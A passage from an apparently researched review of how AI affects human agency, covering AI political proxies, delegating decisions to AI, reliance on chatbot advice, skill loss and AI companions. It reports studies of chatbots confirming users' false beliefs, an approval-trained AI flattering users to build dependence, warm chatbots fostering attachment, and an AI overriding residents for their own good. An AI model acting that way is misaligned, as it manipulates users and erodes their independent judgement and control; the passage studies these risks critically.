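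Governments can use cheap expertise too. In East Germany's last years, the Stasi, its secret police, needed about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. Page warns that a totalitarian state could assign an AI agent to every citizen for a fraction of what the Stasi cost.

### Alerts and representatives

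In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo (2026) mostly compares the training of AI models with theories of how judges should decide cases. Towards the end, he considers what AI could do for people who are affected by lawmaking but have no time to take part in it.

Suppose a city plans to scrap the night bus that a hospital cleaner takes home, and the council will discuss it in the afternoon, while she is asleep. In the modest version of Caputo's idea, an AI with information about her bus use alerts her to the meeting. In the more ambitious version, an AI agent attends and speaks for her, based on her preferences. Agents could do the same in state and federal lawmaking, so legislators would depend less on occasional elections to learn what people want. Caputo thinks even the alerts would bring substantial benefits, but he doubts that people should let AI replace their participation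 completely.

With the alert, the cleaner still decides what to say. She might change her mind if she heard that the money would pay for a school bus. An agent could state her interest in the night bus accurately, but it would have to guess how she would weigh that against the school bus.

Caputo sees similar gains in private dealings. A website earns too little from each visitor's attention for anyone to negotiate over it, so legislators have resorted to blunt rules such as cookie notices. An AI agent could bargain for a small payment on every visit, if the payments exceeded the cost of running the agent.

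### A personal political proxy

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take the idea of representation much further in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). In an excerpt from the book, *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, they argue that representative democracy conveys too little information about what voters want. Voters choose between candidates based on a few big issues, and the winner has to guess their views on the rest. Ballot measures are more specific, but voters can only say yes or no. A popular idea can fail because of its wording, and another vote can be years away.

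An AI that knew a voter's views could advise her on how to vote, as some websites already do after asking a few questions. If that made voting easier, ballots could carry hundreds of items. A more speculative version would vote for her when her past choices made her position clear, and consult her when they didn't. In the most radical version, millions of these proxies would form a legislature that debated and voted on laws, and would refer to each voter the issues she cared about most.

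Schneier and Sanders think AI proxies could help people who are poorly served by elections. Poorer citizens vote less, and members of a minority can lose in every district. If their proxies were equally good, someone working two jobs would have as diligent a representative as a retired lawyer. AI could also speak for children, animals and future generations, though it would have no vote.

They admit that a proxy could misread its owner, favour the company that built it or be hacked. Their book proposes public AI models built to serve citizens instead of shareholders, according to the review *How AI Could Save Democracy Instead of Destroying It*. To catch misreadings, the proxy could guess its owner's answer to a new question and then ask her. Wrong guesses would indicate that the proxy needs to consult her more often and help her judge how far to trust it.

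This check works only if she has a view of her own to compare with the guess. If she has never thought about a bond for new water pipes and the proxy predicts that she would oppose it, she may agree with the prediction. The proxy will then record a correct guess, so its measured accuracy could rise as she thinks less about the issues.

Schneier and Sanders recognise the danger of letting AI act as a person's political proxy. People form political preferences through education and argument, so a proxy can't assume those preferences already exist. Someone who accepts an AI's version of her views may lose any conviction of her own. Schneier and Sanders would accept people forgetting how to drive, but not how to govern themselves, and they suggest that society may limit AI to helping people deliberate.

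### Deliberation among millions

In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore works from the theory that laws are legitimate only if they come out of a public exchange of reasons that includes everyone as an equal. Such exchanges work only in small groups. She puts the limit somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, beyond which a society has to leave deliberation to representatives and exclude almost everybody else. France tried to include more people with its Great National Debate of 2019, a two-month exercise for millions of citizens that used little technology.

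Landemore gives up the ideal of a whole nation taking part in one conversation and sketches two substitutes. In mass online deliberation, many people would work on different parts of a question while algorithms organised the results. A country could instead hold many small assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and rotate the members, so that over time they encountered the full range of views. In the published version, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, she answers the title's question with "a qualified yes".

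Some tools already exist, and researchers have begun to test them. Micah Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), mentions Polis, which finds clusters of agreement in large groups. He also warns that participants could lose trust in such exercises if the AI is opaque, and that private companies could end up owning the infrastructure. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that a chatbot about a French citizens' convention was valuable because outsiders could check which experts had spoken and what they had said. She did not think it was yet a tool for mass deliberation.

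Landemore rejects a simpler scheme in which citizens write down their opinions and an AI merges them into a programme for politicians to carry out. The result would be far more informative than a poll, but nobody would have to answer anyone else's reasons. A legislature of proxies has the same defect unless the proxies' owners follow the debate. The cleaner's agent might receive an excellent argument for the school bus that the cleaner never hears. But Landemore leaves some room for AI that predicts what a fully inclusive deliberation would have concluded, because better laws might make up for part of the loss in legitimacy.

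The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says this work offers important insights about deliberation but is too narrow as a model of democracy. People also gain influence by organising, for example in parties or in unions, which can strike for higher wages, whereas a randomly selected assembly can only recommend them.

### Handing decisions to trustworthy AI

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation", and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that human decision-makers are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in every respect.

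Suppose a city has spent twenty years building cheap flood defences that fail, because each council wanted to finish something before the next election. An AI that does not face elections then chooses a scheme that works. The residents now have the dry homes they wanted, so their wishes have had more effect than before.

Davidson makes this argument only for AI that people have strong evidence to trust. He says many oversight problems might disappear if everybody had an AI that actively represented their political interests. He expects power to become more concentrated, partly because owners of capital would keep their income, but he doubts that everyone would lose power.

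Kulveit replied in the comments that Davidson has to specify whom a government's AI is aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves one person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Kulveit also argued that formal power may not give someone real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

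Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II lost his throne after they defied Parliament. Davidson asked why leaders who saw that they were losing power wouldn't just change the AI's goals. One possible answer, in his own notes, is that people may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies may stop offering truthful AI and the warning may never come. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubted that the market would suppress the truth so thoroughly.

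### A trustee and a voter

Even if the AI is aligned with the public, Davidson's argument doesn't show that people would have control. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, but people can get the outcomes they want without controlling them.

People can benefit from how their affairs are managed without controlling them. A trustee might invest a woman's inheritance better than she could and pay her more every year, but she has no control over the money if she can't dismiss the trustee or change the instructions. Judged by results, she is better off than a citizen who has one vote among millions and may use it badly. But the citizen holds her small influence as an equal, and she and her fellow citizens can vote out a government for reasons that the government considers foolish.

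One way to tell whether people control an AI, rather than just benefit from it, is to see what happens when they change their minds. Suppose a town's AI makes 100 decisions a year and residents approve of 90, compared with 60 under the old council. The residents then come to care more about quiet streets than about low taxes. If the AI changes its decisions to match, they have gained control, as Davidson hopes. If it predicts that they would regret the change and carries on as before, they no longer decide anything, though they may still be well governed.

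The phrase "what people would have wanted" can mean what they would say if asked or what they would say if they were wiser. An AI that acts on the first meaning is taking instructions from people, but one that acts on the second can overrule them for their own good, as a parent can.

A defender could answer that voters have little control to lose. One vote almost never decides an election, and an AI that listened to every resident might be more responsive to each of them than any council was. This is a good answer if residents can still judge the results, change the instructions and take the decisions back. But those abilities are hard to keep when the AI is much better at the job than they are. Residents who can't follow its reasoning may have to wait years for results before they can judge it, and by then nobody in town may know how to run the water supply without it.

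Caputo expects strong pressure to let AI make decisions wherever it does better than people, and thinks the law will have to protect any decisions people want to keep for themselves. Davidson's argument also leaves out how people form their wishes, which is half of agency. AI can help people get what they want without helping them work out what they want.

### Public debate without automated decisions

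Lazar supports part of the hopeful view. He and Lorenzo Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but use them to strengthen public debate, in which citizens look for information, find allies and hold leaders to account. They think some parts of the democratic process have value apart from their results, and that automating those parts would destroy some of it. People who disagree deeply also need a fair and open procedure for settling their disputes, and a model's prediction of how they would vote cannot replace that procedure.

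Rosie and the bus alert meet this standard, but a proxy that votes does not. A model that summarises thousands of public comments for a legislature is harder to classify, because it casts no vote but legislators may never see what it leaves out.

### Altman's dilemma

AI can also damage decisions that people still make themselves. David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, has long studied citizens' initiatives, in which voters propose a law and put it on the ballot. He regards them as safety valves for democracies, but in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) he argues that AI will make them cheaper and more frequent, and may thereby undermine what makes them legitimate.

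Altman imagines a European country in 2029. An AI system with hidden backers detects public anxiety about immigration and the economy, and intensifies it with messages that seem to come from neighbours. It drafts a legally sound initiative for mass deportations and a near-total halt to new asylum claims, then directs volunteers to the people most likely to sign. Collecting the signatures takes days instead of years. Fake accounts posing as mothers and retired soldiers argue for the measure in thousands of online forums, and a political leader appears to endorse it in a fake recording. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. Although citizens proposed and approved the law as the constitution requires, the country falls into a constitutional crisis.

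The scenario is fictional, and it combines fraud with help that would be harmless if others used it. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use the same drafting tool to write a sound initiative on rents. Wealthy campaigns can already pay people to collect signatures, so the old costs never stopped them. But those costs also slowed campaigns down, which gave opponents time to organise and voters time to think. Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of items, which would leave voters much less time to consider each one.

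According to democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?*, Altman proposes watermarks on AI-made political material, independent audits of algorithms, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and a cooling-off period. The cooling-off period looks the most promising, because it would restore some of the lost time while still letting the tenants produce a draft easily. Watermarks would probably help less, since a campaign that wants to deceive voters can choose a model that doesn't add them.

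## Does reliance on AI advice grow or correct itself?

An AI that checks politicians' claims or speaks for a voter gives her more control only if she can tell when it is wrong and stop following it. If people learn to do this, their reliance on AI (the share of their choices that follow its advice) should settle near the level that the quality of the advice justifies. But if using AI makes people less inclined to question it, reliance could keep growing even when the advice is bad.

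### Signs of distortion in everyday use

The broadest evidence on ordinary conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?*. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The four looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a user situationally disempowered:

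- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, such as a user's suspicion that his colleagues and the police are spying on him together.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral verdicts to the chatbot, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, such as the text that ends a relationship.

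To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test against human labels, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would still pass.

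Severe cases were rare: the most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

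This potential doesn't always lead to harm. Patients depend on doctors for prescriptions and for an understanding of their illness, which creates the same potential, but a good doctor doesn't abuse it. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for signs of actual distortion, such as users acting on false beliefs or regretting what they had done. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since some users may not notice a distortion and others may regret a message without telling the chatbot.

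Claude agreed too readily with what users already suspected more often than it made things up, which it rarely did. Users asked for that agreement and built on it. Most conversations that could distort beliefs became more extreme as they went on. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly stayed at the same level. Those users came back for the next instruction but didn't hand over bigger decisions.

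To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 other conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during that year, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise. Anthropic released new models around June, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Signs of actual distortion also rose in the summer, then fell at the end of the period.

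Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had taken actions they regretted. People apparently react against bad advice once they recognise it. A false belief is harder to correct this way because the person who holds it thinks the chatbot was right.

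A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings might reward the behaviour that misleads people. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, using 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies this model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. The extra training on honesty and harmlessness seems to have prevented a large increase in such replies without substantially reducing them.

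All of this evidence comes from one company's product, and other chatbots attract different users and behave differently. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the same person relied on Claude more in June than in January. The rise during 2025 may therefore be weak evidence of how reliance develops in any individual.

### A model of growing reliance

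*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes mathematically how one person's reliance might change. It responds to an old idea in AI safety that an AI that can only talk is safe because people can ignore it. Oberman accepts that people can ignore any single answer, but thinks they may become less likely to do so over a long relationship. In his example, a driver who finds that an assistant's directions are usually right stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

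Let e(t) be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice in round t, so that 0 means ignoring it completely and 1 means always obeying it. Reliance then changes according to

e(t+1) = (1 − d)e(t) + h(1 − e(t)),

where h is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and d is how fast reliance fades. The last part of the equation shrinks as reliance grows, because less independent behaviour remains to be won over.

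If h = 0.1, d = 0.05 and reliance starts at zero, it reaches 0.10 after one round. In the second round, 5% of that fades, leaving 0.095, and the messages add a tenth of the difference between 0.10 and 1, or 0.09, for a total of 0.185. Reliance is 0.257 after three rounds and about 0.54 after ten. It grows more slowly each round and levels off at h/(h + d), or about 0.67, where the gains only replace what fades.

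With these values, reliance also falls more slowly than it rises. It takes about five rounds to rise from zero to a third. If the AI continues to build reliance to 0.67 and then stops, reliance takes about 14 rounds to fall back to a third. But these numbers are only an illustration, and Oberman doesn't estimate h or d from the behaviour of real people.

His main result concerns the adviser's incentives. Suppose a company trains an AI to maximise users' approval. Suppose also that users who rely more on the AI question its answers less and so rate them higher. In each round, the AI can give the most useful answer or send a message that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user. The message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and lowers approval in that round, but it raises approval in every later round.

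In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points in that round and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in each later round. Reliance doesn't fade, but each round's approval counts for 5% less than the previous round's. If the first message of a 15-round relationship builds reliance, the 14 later rounds add about 0.097 points, slightly less than the initial loss. In a 16-round relationship, the later rounds add about 0.102 points, slightly more than the loss. An AI rewarded for approval would therefore build reliance in a long enough relationship, even without deception or a plan to gain power. In a relationship without a fixed end, the same AI would keep building reliance until it reached about 0.47.

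A safety check at launch would miss this, because the user doesn't rely on the AI yet. Oberman considers two other safeguards. One is a cap, an outside limit on reliance that the conversation can't change. In his simplest example, a cap of 0.2 guarantees a person at least 80% of the value they could secure alone, however badly the AI behaves. But the AI still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap, and it's hard to see how a company could limit how often people agree with a chatbot.

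A memory reset instead returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. With resets every 15 rounds or fewer, the AI in the example never has a reason to build reliance. Users are still vulnerable within a session if they already trust the AI at the start or it gains their trust quickly. Neither safeguard undoes past effects, so someone who quit a good job on bad advice doesn't get the job back. Both also reduce the benefits of a good adviser.

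In this model, even a benevolent adviser reduces a person's power. An AI that always recommends what someone would have done anyway does them no harm now, but they couldn't resist if its advice changed, just as the woman can't dismiss her generous trustee.

Oberman acknowledges that his model leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, changes in what people want, and people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. In the model, bad advice doesn't lower reliance, which fades at the same rate d whether the AI has been right or wrong. This is the most important simplification for the question of whether reliance corrects itself.

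### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Real people can learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the AI which answers to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

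In their third experiment, the fifth conversation was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students, picked at random, had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation. Of these students, 67% abandoned their correct answer if their AI had been accurate until then, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Among students who saw no answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

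The students therefore learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone showed them it was bad. Feedback also had a drawback, because the students who had learned from it that their AI was reliable were the easiest to talk out of a correct answer.

Jones and colleagues expected students to be wary at first and to trust the AI more as it proved reliable. Instead, reliance started high and fell when students saw evidence of errors. Without feedback, it showed no consistent change over the five conversations, so the greater danger for these students was that reliance would stay high, rather than grow. In Oberman's illustration, by contrast, reliance starts at zero and climbs.

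Conversation made the AI more persuasive. It changed the final answer of 42% of students, compared with 17% for a recommendation with no reasons and no chance to reply. Even students who saw the correct answers learned imperfectly. In an earlier experiment that ended with a question these students were unsure about, an AI that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of them.

The participants were psychology students with little at stake, and in the first experiment their conversations averaged just over a minute. People probably take more care over a mortgage than over a physics puzzle. But the students were told in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong, and they still struggled to notice when it was.

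*Learning to Trust* (2026) gives more support to the view that people adapt. Participants used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answers were correct. Their predictions improved steadily over repeated trials, even when the AI was overconfident or was more likely to be wrong when it expressed higher confidence. They could hardly have learned that reversed pattern without finding out which answers were right, so this result fits with the view that feedback is important.

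Many everyday decisions provide little feedback. A programmer usually finds out quickly if AI-written code doesn't run, but a woman who leaves her partner on a chatbot's advice never sees how things would have gone if she had stayed. This may partly explain why *Who's in Charge?* found far more potential for distortion in conversations about relationships than in those about software, though people also have more reason to discuss their values when the subject is personal.

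Reliance on personal advice from AI seems to grow over several days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The Google DeepMind researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had information about them from a survey, or one that knew nothing about them. In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, thought it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice.

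Participants' readiness to follow advice grew only slightly, by about a third of a point on the rating scale between the first day and the last. This increase may have been reasonable if the advice was good. Akbulut and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day could have caused some of the change. Personalisation did not make participants more likely to accept plainly impossible suggestions in a later test.

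The experiment also casts doubt on memory resets. The chatbot with no information about its users kept no memory between sessions, yet those users also became more willing to follow its advice. Oberman's reset works because it returns the person's reliance to its starting level. Wiping a chatbot's memory doesn't change the user's memory or habits, so it may achieve much less in practice.

A longer trial suggests that such changes can level off without going away. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a chatbot's flattery made people more inclined to take their problems to AI relative to friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

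### Skill after the help ends

People also need skill to correct their reliance on AI advice. Jones and colleagues found that students were harder to persuade when they had been confident of their answers, and that true claims persuaded them more than false ones only when they had been very confident. If using AI leaves people knowing less, they will be worse at spotting its mistakes.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after losing AI help. They gave Americans fraction problems and randomly chose some to have access to GPT-5, which had the solutions. After 12 problems they removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone from the start solved 74% and skipped 11%.

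The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap, because someone who couldn't do fractions could stay in the AI group by copying answers. In a second experiment, they first screened people with a test they took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. With this fairer screening, there was still a modest effect on performance, but the evidence that people gave up more easily was weaker.

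In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. Those who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the group without access, which suggests that more capable or determined people were more likely to refuse help.

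*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked for help. A person might therefore use AI every day without losing much skill, provided they still work through problems themselves.

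Fifteen minutes with fractions is too short to show lasting harm, but some studies have followed learners for longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In another trial, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz and did not finish significantly faster.

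Results from schools are similar. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. The paper's own study used records of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It found that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them.

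AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved essay scores but made no detectable difference to what participants learned. Bastani and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 tutor designed to support learning. According to Liu and colleagues, it partly prevented the loss.

These studies mostly concern people who failed to learn something. There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The best-known case comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas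 in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

A drop that large could lead to deaths. But the study had no control group, so different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the drop, and the review found no other direct evidence of skill loss in doctors. Clinics could also argue that doctors' performance without AI doesn't matter if they always have AI. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this benefit.

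Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's agency, as the example of navigating by the stars suggests. Sharma and colleagues count a loss of skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those judgments. The experiments on fractions and programming don't directly measure skills of this kind, but they make the worry about moral deskilling more plausible.

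### What would settle the question

Longer studies would help, since *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks. Field studies are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell what causes what. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used it more.

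*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) observes that studies of repeated use mostly track whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. Counting how often people accept advice isn't enough. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests also finding out whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and could have refused or changed it.

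A convincing trial would last at least a year and randomly assign participants to different versions of the AI. One group could get answers immediately, another only after attempting each problem, and a third could get regular reports on how earlier advice had turned out. As in the tests for agencies, researchers would occasionally plant wrong advice, with participants' consent, and would take the AI away for a day every few months and have everyone solve similar problems alone.

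If people accepted more and more of the wrong advice and did worse on the days without AI, reliance would be growing in the way Oberman fears. If they learned to reject wrong advice while still accepting good advice, reliance would be correcting itself. Results from the group that gets regular reports would show whether feedback is enough to correct reliance outside a laboratory.

Personal advice would be the hardest to test, because the researchers wouldn't know the right answers any more than the participants would. They could ask participants to write down what matters to them before consulting the AI, then ask six months later whether they regret what they did. Regret would be an imperfect measure, since people tend to defend their past choices, but a difference in regret between the groups would be hard to dismiss.

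## Do AI companions and advisers weaken ties between people?

Several large trials have measured whether people who use chatbots later feel lonelier, see fewer people or become less willing to apologise. Researchers can measure these outcomes even though they can rarely tell whether a chatbot gave someone the right advice about a marriage. The results seem to conflict, largely because the trials lasted for different lengths of time and compared chatbots with different alternatives.

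### Relief after a conversation

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that such a chatbot could relieve loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. But according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas thinks companions for teenagers, young men and the elderly, who are often the loneliest, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

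Trials that lasted several weeks found less benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion over the following four weeks. The review also covers a study in which texting with a human peer worked better than chatting with an AI companion.

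In the best-known trial of this kind, Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

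Fang and colleagues also found that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But voice users spent longer with it, and adjusting for something the experiment itself changed can produce misleading differences. The advantage faded among heavy users.

### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

A chatbot can comfort people in the short term and still make them dependent on it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) explain this by distinguishing "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can continue without liking, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

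To test this, they had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional or political topics.

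In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Conversations with the warm versions also lifted users' mood less over time. Yet users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Four weeks of warm conversation did not measurably improve their emotional health or social lives.

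About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern. They estimate one more for every 11 people who have emotional conversations with a warm AI instead of political conversations with a cold one.

This pattern is milder than addiction. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting grew together, as they might in a good friendship. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. But commercial chatbots may be moving towards the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. That level was moderate, because the warmest version put people off. Among 100 models the researchers tested, newer ones tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model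 was a little over halfway to that level.

People could also come to depend on AI companions as they stop contacting other people. Suppose a widower talks to a companion for twenty minutes every evening and feels better each time. A researcher who measured his mood before and after each conversation would record a benefit. But if he used to phone his brother on some of those evenings and has stopped, he may still be lonelier after three months.

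### Why heavy users are lonelier

Heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week could have made someone lonelier and also led them to use the chatbot more.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that using chatbots socially predicted greater loneliness later when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The better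 measure therefore supports the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots, while the single question suggests that using them may then make those people lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Chatbots may be displacing human company, but people who already had less company may also have turned to chatbots. The study can't tell which, because it measured all three at the same survey. More intensive use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later.

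### Two weeks without AI

The strongest evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from a study of people who mostly didn't use it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity. The researchers paid participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked dozens of services.

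The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, the average person who stopped would be less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, while their working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their own choices, which bears directly on agency. Neither of those last two differences had been significant when the AI ban ended.

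Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But only about 8% described turning to people in this way, and 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. Others mentioned having more free time or spending less time on their devices, so the benefit may come partly from reduced screen time, and giving up another app might also have helped.

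The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the researchers had to make assumptions about the missing answers. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have joined. The trial also found no improvement in general well-being or mood.

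Still, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned how long people went without AI, which none of the surveys could do. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of earlier work, had concluded that displacement was documented in some groups but nobody had measured it as a causal effect across a population. The new trial doesn't cover a whole population, but it suggests that an ordinary assistant can displace human contact by making it unnecessary to ask people for help.

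AI could also weaken ties between people without reducing the time they spend together. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal problems with one that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction seemed to depend on how close the AI came to making people feel as well understood as their friends and family did. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering AI expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort.

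### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

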